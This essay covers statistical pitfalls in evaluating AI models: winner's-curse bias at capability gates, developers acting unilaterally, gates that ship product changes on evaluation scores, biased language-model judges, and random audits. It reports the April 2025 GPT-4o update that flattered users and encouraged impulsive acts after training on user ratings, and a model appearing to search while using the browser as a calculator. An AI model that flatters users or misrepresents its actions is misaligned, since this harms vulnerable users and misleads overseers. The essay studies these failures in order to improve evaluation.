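*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error, which is zero on average.

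When equally good options have independent bell-curve errors with standard deviation σ, the top score is too high by an average of 0.56σ with two options, 0.85σ with three and 1.54σ with ten. If σ is 5 points, the best-scoring of ten equally capable models scores about 7.7 points too high on average.

A developer looking for the safest checkpoint at a dangerous-capability gate picks the one with the lowest score, and that score is too low by the same amount. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true capability of 55 and their errors are independent. The lowest score is then about 47 on average, and the chance that it is 50 or less is 82 percent, compared with 16 percent for a single checkpoint. Under the original fixed cost of 50 million dollars, the expected loss rises from 7.9 million to 41 million. The increase comes from comparing the lowest of ten scores with a cut-off meant for a single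 score, since picking one of ten identical checkpoints does no harm in itself.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the models' true scores differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures that a faulty simulation had made too small. For three models with true scores spaced 5 points apart and an error standard deviation of 5 points, the corrected figures imply an overstatement of 2.7 points, up from 1.1. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because a set of unusually easy tasks raises every score without changing the ranking. For ten equally capable models, the overstatement falls from 7.7 points when errors are independent to 5.4 points when they have a correlation of 0.5.

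These effects help explain why the estimates for public leaderboards are modest. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 tasks and 173 models, the two leading models tied at 79.2 percent, an estimated 0.9 points too high. Even an error of that size can matter, because seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

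The overstatement is much larger when a system repeatedly uses the same small test to choose which changes to keep. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final scores were 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 separate items when the test had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above it when the test had 256.

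### Correcting a selected score

The most direct correction is to retest the chosen model on new tasks. Suppose the developer with ten checkpoints at 55 retests the lowest-scoring one on 100 new tasks and releases it only if it again scores 50 or less. The chance of a false release then falls from 82 to 13 percent, and the retest costs 100,000 dollars at 1,000 dollars a task. The developer must accept the result, because moving on to the next checkpoint after each failed retest would raise the chance of a false release to 22.5 percent.

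A single retest is also noisy. Hu and Tang removed the average bias in reported gains by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Better measurement also didn't necessarily lead to better choices. Over whole runs, two more careful rules, one of which confirmed each winner on separate items, did no better than keeping whichever instruction scored higher.

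*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate pool of tasks more thoroughly. Its method fixes a shortlist of candidates and splits the pool many times. In each split, one part sets each candidate's weight and the other measures the weighted result. Averaging over the splits makes the estimate depend less on any one division of the tasks. The method's guarantee covers the average performance of this weighted selection rule, so a developer that releases a single winner can't apply it to that model's score.

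New tasks of the same kind also repeat the same bias. If weak elicitation affects some checkpoints more than others, the lowest score may belong to the checkpoint that testers elicited worst, and a retest with the same tools will give that checkpoint a low score again. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case from another field, in which a prediction model that is accurate overall recommends a treatment with no benefit. This happens because the model's predictions are poor for the treatment it ranks highest, and splitting the data doesn't prevent it.

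Smith and Winkler's own correction is Bayesian. The developer states in advance the true capabilities it expects, then moves each score towards that expectation. Suppose the ten checkpoints' true capabilities follow a bell curve centred on 55 with a standard deviation of 5, equal to the test's σ. Each score should then move halfway to 55. The lowest score is about 44 on average, and the correction raises it to 49.6, which matches that checkpoint's average true capability. The correction requires no extra tasks, but as Ben-Haim objects, the developer needs some basis for its expectation. If it had wrongly centred the curve on 45, the corrected figure would be 5 points too low.

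Xu and colleagues use the test results to estimate how much the winner's score is overstated. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of tasks, rank the models on it, and record how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full test. The correction is the average excess, scaled down because the full test has more tasks. When they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and checked them on the other half, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise. A larger test also reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

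### Ten developers and one dangerous capability

The same problem can arise when each developer tests only one model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want the best for the group, but each judges the action with some independent error. If it is harmful and each member has a probability p of mistakenly approving it, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is

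P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose ten developers each have a model with a true capability of 55. With a σ of 5 and a cut-off of 50, each developer has a 16 percent chance of releasing its model, so the chance that at least one does is 82 percent. The calculation is the same for one developer with ten checkpoints, because in both cases whether any model is released depends on the lowest of ten scores.

Correlated errors make it less likely that at least one developer releases an unacceptable model, whereas in a suite of tests they make it more likely that such a model passes a pass-all gate. The model passes that gate only if every test misses its flaw, which happens more often when the tests' errors coincide. Among developers, one mistake is enough for a release, and when mistakes coincide, there are more occasions when nobody makes one. If the ten developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the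 chance of at least one release falls to 54 percent. But if they all use the same weak elicitation, they may all release.

The curse matters most when the first release causes most of the harm, for example if one developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download. If each developer's customers instead add their own share of harm, the ten mistakes are ten separate losses, and each developer's ordinary cut-off is the right one.

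### Sharing results, stricter cut-offs and votes

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that members of the group share their information. If the ten developers averaged their scores, σ would fall to 1.6 points, and the chance of releasing the models at 55 would be below 0.1 percent. However, sharing takes time, and the details of a dangerous capability may themselves be hazardous. People with the same information may still disagree.

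Developers that can't share results can each use a stricter cut-off. With equal fixed costs and models spread evenly, the best cut-off for ten developers is 42.5. There is then an even chance that someone releases a model exactly at the threshold, and a 6 percent chance that someone releases a model at 55. But each developer would release a safe model at 45 only 31 percent of the time, instead of 84 percent. Someone may still release such a model, but most of the developers lose their revenue from it. Each developer also has to know roughly how many others face the same decision, and to trust them to use the stricter cut-off too.

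The third approach is to let the group or an institution decide. If release required at least six of the ten developers to judge the models safe, the chance of releasing them at 55 would be about 0.2 percent. A vote works only if the losers comply. A national regulator can't bind developers abroad, so the most permissive country may decide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues also question whether only those able to act should vote, since the result will affect many others.

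Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge the historical objection that much progress came from people who defied the majority, and that a rule against acting alone might have stopped them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a later essay, uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues' own response to the objection is that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that acting alone may have helped in the past because other pressures made people too obedient. For AI developers, the pressures may instead favor acting alone, since a company that releases first gains customers.

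Giving every reviewer a veto creates the reverse problem. Suppose a safe model has a true capability of 45, ten reviewers each test it independently, and any score above 50 blocks its release. The chance that at least one reviewer blocks it is again 82 percent. Similarly, a suite that requires a model to pass every test rejects good models when it contains enough tests.

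## Checking that evaluation scores predict results after release

A test can measure what a model does almost without error and still lead to bad decisions. The developer cares about what happens after release, such as how many customers get their problems solved or how much harm attackers do. If changes in the score don't correspond to changes in these outcomes, a more precise score doesn't lead to better decisions.

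Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, studies this problem in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* for companies that often update AI products. These companies can check a new version with a live experiment, or A/B test, which gives the version to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old one. Live experiments take time and traffic, so teams would like to release some changes on evaluation scores alone.

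His main example is an AI agent for customer support. The evaluation measures the share of sampled replies that resolve a request correctly under company policy. The outcome that matters is the share of customers whose problem is solved, meaning they don't need a human agent and don't come back within seven days.

### Agreement with raters and prediction across releases

Developers usually validate an automated evaluation by comparing its ratings with human ratings. High agreement shows that the evaluation distinguishes good replies from bad ones, but not that a version with better replies will solve more customers' problems, since customers may be coming back about something the evaluation doesn't measure.

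To find out whether a change in score predicts a change in outcome, the developer needs a record of how each past change affected both. In medicine, a biomarker that correlates with survival across patients may not predict which treatments prolong survival, so researchers compare many treatments' effects on the biomarker with their effects on survival. They call a measure that passes this check a trial-level surrogate. Schultzberg applies the same check to product changes.

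He proves with a constructed example that studying individual users is no substitute. Suppose every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through the score. A higher score improves the outcome by one point for half of the changes and worsens it by one point for the other half. Within each change, the score accounts for the whole effect on users, but a developer that sees a gain of 2 points still has a 50 percent chance of doing harm.

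### A rule for shipping, killing or testing a change

Under Schultzberg's gate, the developer ships a change if the chance that it doesn't help is at most 10 percent, drops it if the chance that it does help is at most 10 percent, and otherwise runs a live experiment. To calculate these chances, Schultzberg assumes that true score changes and true outcome changes together follow a two-dimensional bell curve.

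Let V be the variance of true score changes across past releases, W the variance of true outcome changes, and c their covariance, which measures how far they move together. The evaluation adds noise with standard deviation σ. For a new change with a given measured gain, the outcome then has a bell-curve distribution with

Slope = c/(V + σ²)

Remaining variance = W − c²/(V + σ²)

The slope is the predicted change in outcome for each point of measured gain. In the support example, true score changes average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 2, and true changes in the resolution rate average 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their squared correlation is 0.6, so c is √0.6 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.465. With a σ of 1, the calculation goes as follows:

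1. The slope is 0.465/(4 + 1) = 0.093.
2. The remaining variance is 0.09 − 0.216/5 = 0.047, a standard deviation of 0.216 points.
3. For a 10 percent risk, the predicted outcome must lie 1.28 standard deviations above zero, at 0.277 points.
4. The measured gain x must therefore satisfy 0.05 + 0.093(x − 0.5) = 0.277, which gives a cut-off of 2.94 points.

The same steps with −0.277 give the cut-off for killing a change. The table shows how both move with the noise:

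| Evaluation noise σ (points) | Ship at or above | Kill at or below | Changes shipped | Changes killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.36 | −2.28 | 18% | 9% |
| 1 | 2.94 | −3.02 | 14% | 6% |
| 2 | 5.18 | −5.90 | 5% | 1% |

Noise lowers the slope and leaves more uncertainty about the outcome, and both effects increase the gain the developer needs before shipping. Without noise, the cut-off for shipping would still be 2.16 points, because even the true score predicts the outcome imperfectly.

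The 10 percent limit suits a developer for which a live experiment costs a tenth as much as shipping a change that doesn't help. It also assumes that every such change costs the same, however much harm it does. A change at the cut-off improves the resolution rate by 0.28 points on average, and the possible harm, weighted by its probability, is only about 0.01 points. If the cost were proportional to the harm, the developer could often ship sooner.

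### Learning the relationship from past releases

The developer has to estimate V, W and c from its records, where noise affects both measurements. In the support example, evaluation noise raises the variance of score changes from 4 to 5. The live experiments have a standard error of 0.3 points, which doubles the variance of outcome changes from 0.09 to 0.18. If the two errors are unrelated, the covariance stays the same, so the squared correlation in the records is

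0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24

A team that saw 0.24 might give up on an evaluation whose true squared correlation is 0.6. Subtracting the known noise variances before calculating the correlation corrects for this error. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation in both measurements. On average, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low and the corrected estimate was 0.03 too high. A typical corrected estimate was still off by about 0.17.

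These errors also affect the gate. With a risk limit of 5 percent and records of 100 changes, about 3 percent of shipped changes were unhelpful on average, but one in five sets of records produced a gate that exceeded the limit. With records of 400 changes, one in 17 did. The correction also fails if the errors in the two measurements are correlated, which may happen when a team scores the same user sessions that its live experiment measures. With an error correlation of 0.5, a true value of 0.6 appeared to be 0.98.

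The past changes must also resemble the next one. Schultzberg simulated a mixture of two kinds of change, meant to resemble prompt edits and model changes. The score predicted the outcome well for the first kind (squared correlation 0.72) but hardly at all for the second (0.02), and the squared correlation for both together was 0.27. When he applied the combined rule to the second kind with a 5 percent limit, 10.6 percent of the shipped changes were unhelpful. He therefore advises teams to define their classes of change before looking at the results.

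Comparisons across whole models are an extreme case of such mixing. Vaccaro and colleagues point to research in which scores on safety benchmarks often rose with general capability. A benchmark may rank weak and strong models correctly only because they differ in general capability, and still be useless for judging a small change to one of them.

### Judges that are less accurate on the new version

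Many evaluations use another language model as the judge. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, its mistakes only shrink the measured gain. Suppose it passes 90 percent of good replies and wrongly passes 5 percent of bad ones. The old version gives good replies to 63 percent of requests and the new one to 65 percent, a true gain of 2 points. The judge then passes

Old version: 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 percent

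New version: 0.90 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 60.25 percent

The measured gain is 1.7 points, which is 85 percent of the true one. A developer that knows this factor can divide by it.

Now suppose the judge passes only 87 percent of the new version's good replies because it recognises that version's style less well. The second line becomes 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 percent, and a true gain of 2.0 points looks like a loss of 0.25. Adding more tasks would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. If the developer knew only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true change could range from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

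A judge can also err in the other direction. Language models tend to favour their own writing, so a judge may overrate a version built on the same model. People can measure the difference by labelling a sample of replies from both versions. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when a judge's bias differs between options, its scores alone may not reveal the best option, however many the developer collects. The paper also warns against having people check only cases with certain scores. Unless the analysis corrects for how the cases were chosen, the estimate can stay wrong even with unlimited checks.

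### Tests on headlines and support agents

Schultzberg tried his method on real data from 183 experiments by Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to make them click. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

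Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise should have lowered the squared correlation by only about a third. After correcting for noise, it was still only 0.023. This put the cut-off for shipping at a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no headline met it and all of them went to a live experiment.

This shows that the gate can detect a useless score, but the test was easy. The judge rated how informative each headline was, while the outcome was clicks, and a headline that withholds the point may well get more clicks. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to show that a score can be precise without predicting the outcome. The experiments were also split into ten classes of 9 to 27 experiments each, too few to tell whether the score worked for some kinds of headline. Because nothing shipped, the data can't show how often the gate would ship an unhelpful change.

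*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), from the Brazilian bank Nubank, reports a more favourable case. It compares ten versions of an agent that helps customers track new cards. Versions that failed fewer automated checks got higher customer satisfaction in live use. The two that reduced failures most, by 20 to 25 points, raised satisfaction by about 37 points, and one that barely improved on the checks had little effect on satisfaction.

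The comparison covers only ten versions. It also leaves out versions that scored badly but might have pleased customers, because the bank had already used the checks to drop unpromising ones. The baseline could only look up articles or call a human, and later versions added abilities such as tracking deliveries and ordering a replacement card. Checks that detect improvements this large may not detect the effect of rewording one instruction.

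### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A live experiment can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), pre-release evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the live experiment seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*,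 that users of this version were more likely to come back daily.

The training helps explain why the tests missed the problem. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The live experiment looked at similar ratings, so a model trained to please users would tend to do well in it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

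Schultzberg's method would not have prevented this release, because it treats the result of the live experiment as the truth. A developer that used thumbs-up ratings as its outcome could have found a strong correlation between evaluation scores and ratings, and released the model even faster. The developer has to choose an outcome close to the harm or benefit it cares about, and that outcome may take months to appear.

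The harm from the release is hard to estimate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the full rollback took about a day, but OpenAI published no estimate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases concern the chatbot in general, so they can't be attributed to an update that lasted a few days. OpenAI's chief executive said the version it restored was also too sycophantic.

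OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the live experiment looks good. That seems sensible, but one failure doesn't show how reliable the testers' doubts are. To find out, OpenAI would need to record such doubts at every launch, including those that went well, and compare them with what happened later.

### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI now compares rates before and after release for misbehaviour that it can count. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and use an automated grader to count how often it misbehaves. After release, they apply the same grader to real use and compare the rates.

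In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while an older set of tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

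The researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. They could not have measured these errors without checking after release. However, the same grader scores both the simulation and real use, so any misbehaviour it overlooks will be missing from both rates, and the check will not reveal it.

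### Missing outcomes and random audits

A developer can compare forecasts with results only for models it releases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where courts learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

Under Schultzberg's rule, only changes with middling scores go to a live experiment. Changes that ship without one reach all users at once, which leaves no comparison group, so the developer learns little about the changes it is most confident in. If teams start to produce changes that raise the score without helping customers, the experiment results may look almost the same as before.

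His remedy is a random audit, in which the developer randomly picks some of the changes it would have shipped and runs a live experiment on each. A small group of users keeps the old version, so the audit doesn't delay the release. In the support example, shipped changes should improve the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average, and a clearly lower average in the audits suggests that the rule no longer works. The developer can audit killed changes in the same way.

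Schultzberg simulated a gate in which changes with large score gains began to do harm partway through. Without audits, 31 percent of the changes shipped after that point were unhelpful, although the limit was 10 percent. Monitoring ordinary live experiments revealed the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs. Auditing 40 percent of shipped changes revealed it in 96 percent of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods with 150 proposed changes each. The audits also cut the number of harmful releases from 59 to 23 per run. Auditing at that rate gives up a good part of the savings from skipping experiments, and Schultzberg leaves the best rate open.

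### Audits of dangerous models

Auditing the models held at a dangerous-capability gate would mean releasing some that the developer believes are dangerous. In the running example, the best cut-off was 38.4 when a false release cost 99 million dollars and a false hold cost 1 million. About 68 percent of the models held at that cut-off are above the threshold, so releasing one at random would cost 67 million dollars on average, whereas the gate's total expected loss is only 0.27 million per model.

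Audits would be much cheaper just above the cut-off, because the cut-off is set where releasing and holding have the same expected loss. For a model that scores 40, a release would cost about 1.3 million dollars more than a hold. But the developer would learn only about models near the cut-off, and each audit would carry a small chance of the full 99 million dollar loss. If that loss represents deaths, few regulators or members of the public would accept the risk to get better data.

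Monitoring models that have passed the gate adds no such danger, but it reveals little about rare disasters. If each release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, it would take about 3,000 releases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A comparison group doesn't help much either, because an attack made with a model's help harms people whether or not they use the model.

The method also needs many past releases that resemble the next one. A frontier developer releases a few models a year, each more capable than the last, and the recorded catastrophic harm is nearly always zero. Correcting for noise cannot reveal how scores relate to outcomes in such records.

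Developers can instead study an outcome between the test score and the harm, such as uplift. If researchers ran uplift trials on a series of models, they could check whether gains on a cheap benchmark predict gains in uplift. The large biology trial covered only one generation of models, so it can't be used to check this. Even if the relationship were strong, experts would still have to judge how uplift translates into actual harm.

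Evidence from limited release has a similar gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that understanding a system's risks requires studying real deployments, including how different users behave and what happens as a result. Trusted partners can provide some of that evidence at low risk, but they are chosen because they are unlike attackers, so their use of the system may not show how attackers would use it.

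Simulated conversations avoid the danger of a release but can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimated rate afterwards. This method won't reveal dangers from new abilities if nothing in the old conversations calls for those abilities.

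Held models may eventually provide some evidence, because developers often release them later with stronger safeguards, or a rival releases a comparable model. If the developer recorded how much harm it expected when it held the model, it could compare that forecast with what happened. The added safeguards would make the model look safer than it was, so little harm after release would be only weak evidence that the hold was unnecessary.
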